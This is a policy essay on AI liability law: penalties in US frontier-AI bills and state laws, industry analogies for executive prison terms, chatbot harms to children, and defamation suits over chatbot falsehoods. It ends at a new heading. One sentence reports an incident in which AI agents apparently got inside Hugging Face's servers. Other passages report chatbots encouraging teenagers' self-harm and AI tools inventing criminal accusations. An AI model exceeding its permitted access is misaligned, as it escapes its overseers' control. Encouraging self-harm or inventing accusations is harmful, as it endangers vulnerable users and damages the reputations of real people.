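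Most duties in the FRONTIER Act carry only civil penalties. A developer that fails to publish a required report, or knowingly publishes a false one about a model, could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each further day counts as another violation. Prison terms apply to violations of emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an order suspending a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anyone who "willfully violates" the order, or "willfully directs, induces, or procures" a violation, faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. In federal criminal law, acting willfully usually means knowing that the conduct is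 unlawful. A company that violates an order without that knowledge could still owe $10 million a day in civil penalties.

The weak point is that courts could do little to review an order before someone goes to prison for disobeying it. An order based on a preliminary determination can take effect as soon as the Secretary serves it and last up to 45 days. During that time, a court could review it only if the developer argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but a defendant in an enforcement case apparently cannot argue that the order was invalid. The Supreme Court accepted a similar rule for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), because the defendants had had a separate chance to contest the prices. That reasoning is weaker for someone who disobeys an order in the first few days, before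 any hearing.

The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that Anthropic had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for civil penalties based on global annual revenue that would rise with repeated violations. Even under a bill with only civil penalties, prison would remain a last resort, since a judge can jail people for contempt if they defy a court order. Developers would get a hearing before they risked jail, but the model would keep running while the government made its case.

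The states have relied on modest fines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have allowed fines ten times as large. Illinois's SB 315, also due to take effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The FRONTIER Act would displace most of these rules by barring states from setting their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic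 risk.

| Law or bill | Who is liable | For what | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill, 2026) | Any person or entity | Breaking or circumventing the ban or the pause, or attempting to | None in the official summary | 20 years; dissolution for companies |
| S. 5616 (bill, 2024; lapsed) | Any person | Releasing a model the government has prohibited | Knowledge | 10 years |
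| FRONTIER Act (bill, 2026), emergency orders | The developer, its affiliates, and others who help break the order after learning of it | Breaking an order to suspend or restrict a model | Willfulness for the crime; none for the civil penalty | 10 years and $1 million per violation; civil, $10 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, reporting duties | Frontier developers | Missing or false reports, unreported incidents | Knowledge for false statements; otherwise none | Civil, $1 million per violation per day |
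| Great American AI Act (draft, 2026) | Frontier developers | Breaking key obligations | Varies by duty | Civil penalties |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Large developers | Missing or false reports, unreported incidents, breaking their own framework | None, but reasonable statements in good faith are exempt | Civil, $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developers | Similar duties, with incident reports due in 72 hours | Generally none | Civil, $1 million, then $3 million |
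| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Large developers | Similar duties, plus annual audits from 2028 | Generally none | Civil penalties |
| GUARD Act (bill, as introduced in 2025) | Anyone who makes or offers a chatbot | Chatbots that solicit minors to sexual conduct or encourage self-harm or violence | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Criminal fine of $100,000 per offence |

### How California lost its perjury clause

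California came close to passing a criminal clause in 2024. Early versions of SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. They required a chief technology officer or more senior executive to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied with the law. Californians also sign driving licence applications under penalty of perjury. The crime carries up to four years in prison, but only for someone who knowingly makes a false statement.

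Opponents described the clause as much broader. Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how other people would misuse their software. Wiener replied that this was false, and he was right about the law, because a wrong prediction is not a lie. But the fear had some basis. A driver knows his own date of birth, whereas an executive who certifies that a model meets an open-ended safety standard is giving an opinion, and a prosecutor could later claim that the executive never believed it.

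In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties. His office said that opponents had misrepresented the clause and that civil penalties would deter lying well enough. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill in September, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also has much lower fines, with a limit of $1 million. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model that used $100 million of computing power. The history of the two bills suggests that a prison clause can damage a bill politically even when it covers only lying, although one bill is weak evidence.

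### When a fine becomes a cost of business

The most common argument for prison is that rich companies can treat a fine as an ordinary expense. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, for example, would take in about $55 million a day, and so would earn $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, in 26 minutes. If it refused an order from the Secretary of Commerce to withdraw its main product, the FRONTIER Act's civil penalty would be $10 million a day, assuming a court counted one violation a day, and the company could still be better off disobeying.

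Larger fines would answer part of this argument. A penalty of 5 per cent of global revenue, along the lines Anthropic suggests, would cost the same company $1 billion, or about 18 days' sales. Legislators can also set a minimum fine. A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley would fine developers at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket, a legislation-summary site. But shareholders pay a company's fine, while the manager who decided to disobey may already have collected a bonus and left.

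The company could not keep paying penalties for long, because the FRONTIER Act requires a court to order it to comply once the attorney general shows that it has broken an emergency order. The threat of prison therefore matters most in the days before a judge rules, and against executives who would defy the judge too. Few executives would do that, but a dangerous model could do irreversible damage within a few days.

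The second argument for prison is that no payment can make up for a catastrophe. This is true, but it supports prison only if the threat changes people's behavior beforehand. When the annual chance of disaster is one in 1,000, a 20-year sentence amounts to at most about a week of expected prison time. Prison is a stronger deterrent against defying an order because the government already knows who received the order and can often see whether the product is still on sale. If an executive who disobeys has a one in two chance of conviction and the sentence is only two years, the expected prison time is one year.

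On that reasoning, the maximum sentence in the Sanders bill matters less than the department's ability to find violations. According to the Office of Senator Sanders, the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. Inspectors could count the operations in a training run if they had access to the data centre's records, but they could not check a secret run in another country, however long the sentence.

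### What prison has done in other industries

Supporters of the third argument, that executives pay attention to personal risk, can cite several industries where the law already threatens executives with prison, but the results there have been mixed.

In finance, the closest parallel to the perjury clause is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their company's financial reports. Certifying a report they know to be false carries up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if they do it willfully. In 2008 Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys compared company accounts from before and after the law. They found that companies relied less on accounting estimates to make their profits look better, and more on real decisions such as cutting research spending or offering discounts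 to bring sales forward. The law also tightened auditing, so the threat of prison can explain only part of the change. An AI developer that feared prosecution for a false certificate might likewise stop overstating its safety tests but run fewer of them.

The first chief executive charged under the certification rule was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but Scrushy denied knowing about the fraud and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later, a judge in a shareholder suit held him responsible and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. Prosecutors can use a certificate to show who signed it, but they must still prove that the signatory knew it was false. Civil suits have a lower standard of proof.

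Food law avoids that difficulty for minor crimes. Under *United States v. Park* (1975), prosecutors can convict an executive of a misdemeanour if he had the authority to prevent a violation and did not, even if he did not intend to break the law. John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, was fined $250 over rats in a warehouse he was responsible for. In 2015 a judge sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster to three months each over eggs that had spread salmonella across the country. They had pleaded guilty, but prosecutors accepted that they did not know the eggs were contaminated. A ten-year sentence would be hard to justify under this standard, and even three months is controversial.

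The longest prison sentences for food safety crimes have gone to people who knew about the danger. Stewart Parnell, who ran the Peanut Corporation of America, was sentenced to 28 years in 2015 for shipping products despite tests that found salmonella and for deceiving customers about the tests. The outbreak linked to his company killed nine people. His emails were key evidence against him, as internal test reports might be against an AI executive. It is hard to tell whether such convictions make food safer, because prosecutors bring very few of these cases and outbreaks depend on many other factors.

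Workplace-safety law shows that criminal penalties can go largely unused. An American employer who kills a worker by willfully breaking a safety rule faces at most six months in prison for a first offence. In the half-century after Congress set this penalty in 1970, prosecutors brought little more than a hundred cases under it. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, a jury convicted Don Blankenship, the chief executive of the mine's owner, of conspiring to break mine-safety rules. The jury acquitted him of more serious charges involving false statements, and he served a year in prison.

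Publicity may achieve more in that field. The economist Matthew Johnson found in 2020 that when the federal safety regulator issued a press release about one workplace's serious violations, nearby workplaces in the same industry complied better. One press release had about the same effect as 210 inspections. Frontier developers are already in the news, so another bad headline may matter less to them than to a small factory. Johnson's result is still a good reason to publicize safety violations promptly, whatever the penalty.

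Britain already has a criminal offence similar to what some people want for AI. Since 2016, a senior banker whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can face up to seven years in prison. Nobody had been prosecuted by the mid-2020s, partly because the offence applies only after a bank fails. The same reforms made banks record which senior manager is responsible for what, and let regulators fine or ban those managers without a criminal trial. Unlike the criminal offence, these measures have been used. In a 2020 survey by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, the great majority of firms thought the reforms had improved behaviour, though firms may not be candid with their own regulator.

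### Objections to prison

The case against prison is strongest where the crime is vague. A 20-year sentence should not depend on whether a system beats people in "most domains or tasks", because two honest experts could disagree about that and nobody can be sure of the answer before training ends. Counting computing operations is much clearer, but the count is only a rough guide to danger. Anthropic (2026) suggests that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. A capability test suits regulators but is a poor definition of a crime. The FRONTIER Act takes a better approach, in which an official judges the danger and writes a specific order, and the crime is disobeying that order. Hawley's AI Agent Accountability Act would rely on juries to decide what counts as reckless.

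*Junior staff could take the blame for decisions made above them.* An engineer who knows about an emergency order but keeps the model running on her manager's instructions would be breaking it. At HealthSouth, subordinates went to prison for the fraud and the chief executive did not. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by covering whoever directs the violation, but prosecutors would need evidence of the instruction. SB 1047 required a senior executive to sign its certificate, which made clear in advance who was responsible. A law could also require each developer to name the executive who will carry out any order to stop.

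Fear of prosecution can also make companies hide incidents. Aviation regulators address this by waiving fines and suspensions for pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes, unless the pilots committed a crime or had an accident. A law that punishes people for the incident itself discourages such reporting. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem. A developer must report an escape or other serious incident within 72 hours, but neither the incident nor a late report is a crime under the bill. Lying in the report probably is a crime, because a general federal law already sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for knowingly and willfully making false statements to the government. That law probably does not cover a false report that a company publishes only on its own website, and Congress could close this gap.

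Researchers may leave if their work could put them in prison, but some support the strictest bill, the Sanders bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed it. Scholz said that on the current path the most likely outcome was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". People who sign public statements are not a representative sample of the workforce, so this shows only that researchers disagree.

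The size of the loss would depend on what the law made a crime. A researcher who obeys orders has little to fear from the FRONTIER Act. The Sanders bill would make much of a frontier researcher's present job illegal during the pause, and those who wanted to carry on would have to go abroad even if the penalty were a fine. The bill also seeks a worldwide ban, which would remove that option, but no international agreement on one exists. Fortune considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

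Proving intent is another difficulty. It would be almost impossible after an accident like the one at OpenAI, where no employee seems to have known that agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, but it is far easier when the defendant has received a written order. Orders to stop using a model internally are an exception, because outsiders cannot see whether a laboratory has switched the model off, and prosecutors would depend on employees to tell them. Restoring the whistleblower protections from the June draft would therefore strengthen the prison clause more than a longer sentence would.

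Officials could also misuse the power. The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss, and a hostile administration could suspend, on thin evidence, a company that its political rivals favour. Orders lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding, but even a month's suspension could badly damage a developer. Requiring a judge's approval within a day or two of the order would reduce the danger with little loss of safety, and nobody should go to prison for disobeying an order that no court could review.

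### Chatbots that harm children

Congress has moved faster on harm to children than on catastrophic risk. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously in April 2026. The bill would make it a crime to offer chatbots that solicit minors for sexual conduct or encourage suicide, self-harm or violence. As introduced, it required proof that the defendant knew of the problem or recklessly disregarded it. It also required chatbot companies to check users' ages and barred them from offering AI companions to minors.

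The GUARD Act defines its crimes by the harm involved, whereas the weakness of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was that it prohibited a form of access. The difficulty is deciding how much risk should be criminal. As introduced, the offence concerning sexual conduct depended on whether the chatbot posed a risk of soliciting minors. Suppose a company's filters fail once in 100,000 conversations with teenagers, and it holds ten million such conversations a day. From its own tests, the company would expect about 100 failures a day, so it would know there is a risk even if its filters were the best available. Congress should limit the crime to serious risks that the company could reasonably have reduced. Otherwise, the safest way for companies to avoid prosecution would be to shut out teenagers altogether or refuse any mention of suicide, even to a child asking for help.

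The AI LEAD Act, which the Democratic senator Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, relies on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. It would treat AI systems as products and allow claims for defective design and inadequate warnings. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general could sue without proving that anybody at the company knew what the chatbot was telling a particular child.

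Families are already using this approach under state law. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. She accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family, and OpenAI replied that he had misused the product.

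These suits seem to have led both companies to change their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and in October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18. The lawsuits were only part of the pressure, since both companies also faced bad publicity, a federal inquiry and the prospect of new laws.

The weakness of private suits is that they can settle before trial. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether its design was defective. A settlement gives the family money and spares them a trial, but other parents learn little about what the company knew. The AI LEAD Act would help because an attorney general could bring the same claim and insist on publishing the evidence.

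Prosecutors should still be able to charge a company whose managers read reports that their chatbot was urging children to hurt themselves and left it running. The GUARD Act as introduced would punish this conduct with a fine of up to $100,000 per offence and no prison term. That maximum is less than the fixed $150,000 that federal law already lets a victim claim over one leaked intimate picture.

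## Who pays when a chatbot states a damaging falsehood?

So far, the person the falsehood is about has usually borne the loss. No American court seems to have awarded damages against an AI company for defamation, meaning a false statement that harms someone's reputation. American plaintiffs have to prove that somebody at the company was at fault, but nobody there reads a chatbot's answers before users do. In May 2026 a court in Munich did not consider whether anyone was to blame when it ordered Google to stop showing false statements about two publishers, but the publishers received no damages.

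### What a plaintiff has to prove

Defamation rules differ between American states, but a plaintiff generally has to prove a false and damaging statement of fact, its publication to at least one other person, fault and damage. Written defamation is called libel, and most of what chatbots produce is written.

A statement of fact, publication and damage are all harder to prove when no human wrote the words. A newspaper can hardly deny that its news pages state facts, but a chatbot company can argue that its answers are not statements of fact because it warns users that they may be wrong. Publication is harder to prove because everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same article, whereas a chatbot may write a new answer for each user. The victim sees only the answers that he or his friends ask for, and the company holds any records of the rest. Damage is also hard to show, since a customer who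 reads a false answer and goes elsewhere rarely explains why.

Fault is the hardest element to prove. Private individuals generally have to prove at least negligence. Public figures must prove "actual malice", which means knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was, and does not require spite. They need clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the defendant is an organisation, they must also show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. At a newspaper those people are the reporter and the editor, but a chatbot company may have nobody in that position.

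In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), published as the first lawsuits were beginning, law professor Eugene Volokh argued that a general warning about errors should not protect AI companies, any more than it would protect a newspaper. He described two ways to prove fault. A victim could tell the company about a particular falsehood, so that it would know the statement was false if it let the model keep producing it. A private person who had lost money could argue that the company had designed the system carelessly, for example by not checking whether the quotations it produced were real. Cases since then have tested parts of this argument, but none has reached a jury verdict.

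| Case | Alleged falsehood | Result so far | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle v. Microsoft (Maryland, 2023) | Bing confused an aerospace educator with a convicted extremist of nearly the same name | Sent to arbitration, October 2024 | None made public |
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia, 2023) | A gun-rights group had accused a radio host of embezzlement | OpenAI won, May 2025 | None |
| Starbuck v. Meta (Delaware, 2025) | An activist took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Settled, August 2025 | Not disclosed |
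| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota, 2025) | A solar company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales | Returned to state court, January 2026 | $24.7 million of losses claimed for 2024 |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware, 2025) | The same activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 | $15 million sought |
| Two publishers v. Google (Munich, 2026) | The publishers ran subscription scams | Interim injunction, May 2026 | No damages; up to €250,000 for each breach |

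### A reader who did not believe it

In 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary wrongly described it as a case against Mark Walters, a radio host, for embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had no part in the lawsuit. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the summary was false.

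Walters sued OpenAI. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted the company summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence could not support a verdict for the other side. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her three independent reasons at length.

The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. He had seen repeated warnings about errors, he knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and the version he was using was trained on data from before the lawsuit.

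Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make false statements. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every mistake no matter how hard it had worked to prevent them. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts industry-leading, and Walters offered no evidence to the contrary.

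Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. He could not claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The ruling in Walters v. OpenAI is a weak guide to other cases because it comes from a trial court and the only known reader of the false statement was a sceptical journalist who checked it. Goldman, a law professor, thought Walters should never have sued, but he noted two parts of the reasoning that could matter in other cases. If warnings are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. And because OpenAI is the largest firm in the field, it largely sets the industry standard that a court uses to judge its care. A plaintiff could challenge that standard by hiring an expert to compare error rates across models, which Walters did not do.

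AEI (2025), a free-market think tank, defended the outcome as good policy because it rewards companies for warning users and working to reduce errors. On this view, the victim should sue the newspaper that prints a chatbot's false claim, since its staff could have checked it. Walters's lawyers had already argued that a warning should not be enough, comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins by admitting that the story may not be true, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). The AEI argument works well for journalists, whose job is to check, but less well for somebody choosing between two builders, who has no reason to spend an hour and a half doing so.

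### Customers who did

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says that its customers believed false claims about it on Google. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers blamed Google search results stating that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, although no government had ever sued it.

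Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota court in March 2025 and claimed losses of $24.7 million for 2024 alone. Google moved the case to federal court. Large corporations usually prefer federal court, partly because federal judges are more likely to dismiss a case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back because Google had missed the deadline for moving it. Google already knew how much was at stake from the letter that came with the complaint. Ten months after Wolf River served its complaint, the only thing it had established was which court would hear the case.

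Wolf River's claim against Google is the most promising American claim for damages so far, because the company can point to lost contracts and to customers who may testify about why they left. It may need to prove only negligence, unless Google persuades the court that Wolf River is a public figure. The case would then be the first proper test of negligence, Volokh's second route to fault. Wolf River will still have to show what a careful search company would have done, such as checking an accusation against the pages the AI had drawn on.

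Other victims may never reach a jury, because the terms they accepted as users require arbitration, a private hearing in place of a trial. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft after its Bing search engine mixed him up with Jeffrey Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. Microsoft relied on its user agreement, and a federal judge sent the case to arbitration. An arbitrator may still compensate him, but the decision will not set a precedent for later victims.

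### What changes when the victim complains

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has repeatedly told AI companies that their systems were generating false claims about him. He sued Meta in April 2025, and they settled in August, after which he advised the company on AI bias. The settlement terms are unknown, according to techyes' *Anti-diversity activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google now*. The article also cites the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that, as of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. No award has come to light since.

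In October 2025, Robert Starbuck sued Google for $15 million. The Delaware judge's opinion, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included accusations of rape and stalking, four claims that he had joined the Capitol riot, and a claim that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of this was true. It told the press that the lawsuit mostly concerned errors by its older chatbot, Bard, and that it had addressed those errors in 2023 (PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*), but all 22 statements date from 2025.

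Google asked Judge Adams to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else saw the statements, that Google acted with actual malice, or that he suffered damage. She refused on 24 July 2026. At this stage Delaware judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and ask only whether he could possibly win. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), an interview with Volokh, describes this test as unusually permissive.

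Some of the allegations that passed this test are weak. Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and being deliberately biased against him. A chatbot usually has no access to records of other people's conversations, and it can make up claims about how it was designed as easily as it can make up a criminal record. Adams accepted only that the admissions might be accurate, and she called the theory of deliberate bias sensational.

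The complaints Starbuck made to Google are much better evidence. He posted about Bard's statements in December 2023, and a Google employee began corresponding with him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department then received two letters, on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements appeared two days after the August letter. If the letters described the accusations in those statements and reached people who could have stopped them, those people may have known that the statements were false. The contents of the letters are not yet in evidence, so discovery, in which each side has to hand over documents, will show how much Google knew.

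Volokh's first route to fault has therefore survived one early test, but it has limits. A letter about the Capitol riot does not give Google notice of a false claim its AI has not yet made about a shooting. Starbuck can argue that after dozens of false accusations Google knew its system was generally unreliable about him, but a jury would have to decide whether this made Google reckless about each new statement.

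If only the engineers' knowledge counted, a company would also have an incentive to protect itself by leaving complaints with its lawyers. Google argued that a letter to its legal department was not enough to show that it knew, and Adams declined to rule, before discovery, that the department had no responsibility for the AI's output. Courts should go further and treat a company as knowing the contents of any clear complaint sent to its published address, because the victim cannot know which team to write to.

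### The Munich order

In January 2026 a search for Verlagshaus24, an online bookshop, together with the German word for "scam", produced an AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results. Google's search box had suggested adding "scam". The overview began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious practices, luring customers into subscription traps and changing its name to avoid detection. The AI had confused the shop with unrelated companies. One of the sources it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the shop.

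The two publishers behind the shop emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. A similar overview appeared eight days later. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making or spreading eight allegations about one publisher and seven about the other, in the form shown in the overviews. If Google disobeys, the court can fine it up to €250,000 for each breach or detain members of its management for up to six months at a time. The publishers had asked for an interim injunction, so damages were not at issue. Google must pay 80 per cent of the court fees and of the publishers' lawyers' costs, whereas American plaintiffs usually pay their own lawyers even if they win.

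German law lets a person demand an end to an unlawful interference even if nobody was careless, so the court did not need to find anyone at fault. The main dispute was whether the overview was Google's own statement. Under German law, a search engine is normally liable for a linked page only if it fails to act after learning of an obvious violation. The judges held that this protection did not apply, because the overview answered the question in its own words and structure, and above all because it contained accusations that none of the linked pages made. Only Google could influence the algorithms that produced them. For the same reason, Google could not rely on the protection that European law gives to companies hosting other people's content.

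Google pointed out that the text had already changed and newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious firm. The court still saw a risk of repetition because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached and could not rule out the old text returning.

Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No appeal decision was publicly known by early December. An appeal would go to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, whose rulings in interim proceedings are final, so Germany's highest civil court could consider the question only after a full lawsuit.

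Another German court, in Berlin, took a different view on 1 June 2026, when it rejected a perfume maker's claim against Google over AI summaries that compared its products with cheap imitations. According to Beckmann's *LG Berlin II* (2026), the judges held that Google did not steer the content and only provided the technical means of presenting what other websites said. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm commentary, argues that the Berlin reasoning better fits how AI search works and that the Munich approach could encourage companies to remove too much.

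The two rulings are compatible, however. The Berlin case was about whether Google had used a trademark in its own advertising, not whether it had made a statement. In addition, the perfume comparisons appeared on the websites that Google summarised, whereas none of the linked pages accused the publishers of running scams with other companies. A rule that makes a company responsible for what its AI adds to its sources would produce both results.

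### Why the warning helped in Georgia and failed in Munich

Google argued in Munich that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check an overview by following its links. The judges answered that people are usually liable for a false statement even if the reader could have disproved it. They compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. The overview was complete in itself and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. They added that the overview would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link.

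The two results differ partly because Riehl had seen several warnings and did not believe the summary, while the Munich overviews contained no warnings. They also differ because Cason considered how one particular reader would have understood the text, while the German judges considered how an ordinary member of the public would understand it. The publishers therefore did not have to find a customer who had believed the overviews.

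Adams has not decided between these approaches. She found the evidence about Google's disclaimers too limited to judge what users had seen. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike the test used in Georgia, does not require proof that the recipient believed the statement.

A warning should count in a company's favor if it changes what readers do. The best evidence would be how often users check an answer when a warning appears beside it, which the company can measure. If most users act on the answer without checking it, the warning has done little to protect the person the answer accuses. Wolf River's customers could give direct evidence if any of them saw a warning before they cancelled.

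### Fault, strict liability and notice

Suppose an AI search tool invents a fraud conviction for a builder. He loses $400,000 of work before he finds out why, and another $100,000 while his complaint goes unanswered. The company corrects the answer a month later.

Under a fault rule, he recovers the whole $500,000 if he can prove that the company was careless from the start. If it took reasonable care until he complained, he gets nothing for the $400,000 he had already lost, but he may recover the rest because ignoring his complaint was probably careless. Under strict liability, he recovers everything. Under a notice-and-correct rule, which makes a company liable only for what happens after a complaint, he gets $100,000 at most, and he would get nothing if the company had corrected the answer on the day he complained.

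Strict liability would make companies too cautious, even though it seems fair to a builder harmed by a false answer. An accurate answer about a dishonest builder can save a user thousands of dollars, while the search company earns perhaps a few cents from it. If the company has to pay for every mistake but receives almost none of the benefit, it will stop answering questions about people and small businesses even when the answers are useful. American courts also could not easily adopt strict liability, because the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault.

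A notice rule is the easiest to administer because the complaint itself establishes knowledge, which removes most of the argument about state of mind. Parts of such a rule already exist in American law, and Walters could not recover punitive damages because he had not asked for a retraction. The Munich court left open whether Google's duty to check might begin only with a complaint, since the publishers had complained. It rejected Google's argument that the duty should cover only obvious violations. Google can compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone, so checking is not a great burden. Grünecker expects this part of the judgment to matter more to search companies than the ruling that the overviews were Google's own words.

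A rule based on notice alone requires the victim to discover the falsehood first. If only one victim in ten finds out, the company has no reason to prevent the other nine falsehoods, and Wolf River would recover nothing for contracts it lost before it knew why customers were leaving. Combining Volokh's two routes would work better. The company would owe compensation for financial losses from before the complaint if it had been careless, and for losses from after the complaint if it failed to check and correct the statement. Victims would still need access to the company's records to prove carelessness, so the early rulings on discovery are important.

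Any notice rule also needs some protection against false complaints, because a builder who did defraud his customers can send one too. In Munich, Google produced reviews by customers who said they had paid for subscriptions and received nothing. The judges said that reviews by unknown people did not prove this, and that Google had to prove the accusations because they were serious. If a company must either prove an unflattering statement or remove it, removal will usually be cheaper, even when the statement is accurate. In the United States, the plaintiff generally has to prove falsity when the subject is of public concern, which protects accurate warnings better but leaves more victims without a remedy. A sensible compromise would require the complainant to explain what is wrong and supply some evidence, such as a court record, before the company has to act.

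Americans also have little access to the kind of order the publishers obtained in Munich less than four months after their first complaint. American judges have traditionally refused to ban statements before a trial has shown that they are defamatory, because such a ban may suppress lawful speech. Many American victims mainly want the falsehood to stop, but they usually have to sue for money. The Munich judges gave less weight to free speech because the text came from an algorithm and did not express anybody's conviction. American courts have not settled whether AI output has the same constitutional protection as a person's words.

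The German injunction covers only the listed allegations, so a wholly new false claim about the publishers would need another case. To get compensation for lost sales, the publishers would have to prove intent or negligence, as plaintiffs do in the United States. If Google disobeyed the injunction, German courts would punish it only if it was at fault.

### Why criminal libel fits badly

Several American states still have criminal libel laws, although prosecutors rarely use them. England and Wales abolished the offence in 2010. New Hampshire criminalises defamatory statements that the speaker knows to be false, but a company that has never heard of the victim does not know that its chatbot's statement is false. Even after a complaint, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular employee knew the statement was false and chose to leave it.

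Germany's law is broader because, under section 186 of its criminal code, a person who spreads a damaging allegation that nobody can prove true can be guilty without knowing that it is false. But a person still has to make or pass on the allegation, and German criminal law does not apply to companies. The Munich court used sections 186 and 187 only to assign the burden of proof in the civil case. Because Google's overview contained the kind of accusation that these sections punish, Google had to prove it true.

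Criminal libel also has a record of overreach. In 2018 police in Exeter, New Hampshire, arrested Robert Frese for online comments accusing the police chief of covering up for a corrupt officer. They later dropped the charge for lack of evidence that he knew the accusation was false, but in 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the state's criminal libel law. Extending such laws to AI companies would let officials threaten to prosecute when a chatbot gave unflattering answers about them, and companies would have a strong reason to block even accurate answers.

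Prosecution for libel suits a user who knows that a chatbot's story is false and spreads it to ruin somebody, though the victim can usually sue the user too. If managers refuse to correct a falsehood, the threat of detention in the Munich order works better than prosecution, because it applies only after a court has examined the statements and told the company which ones to stop making.

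## Is prosecution the right answer to sexual deepfakes?

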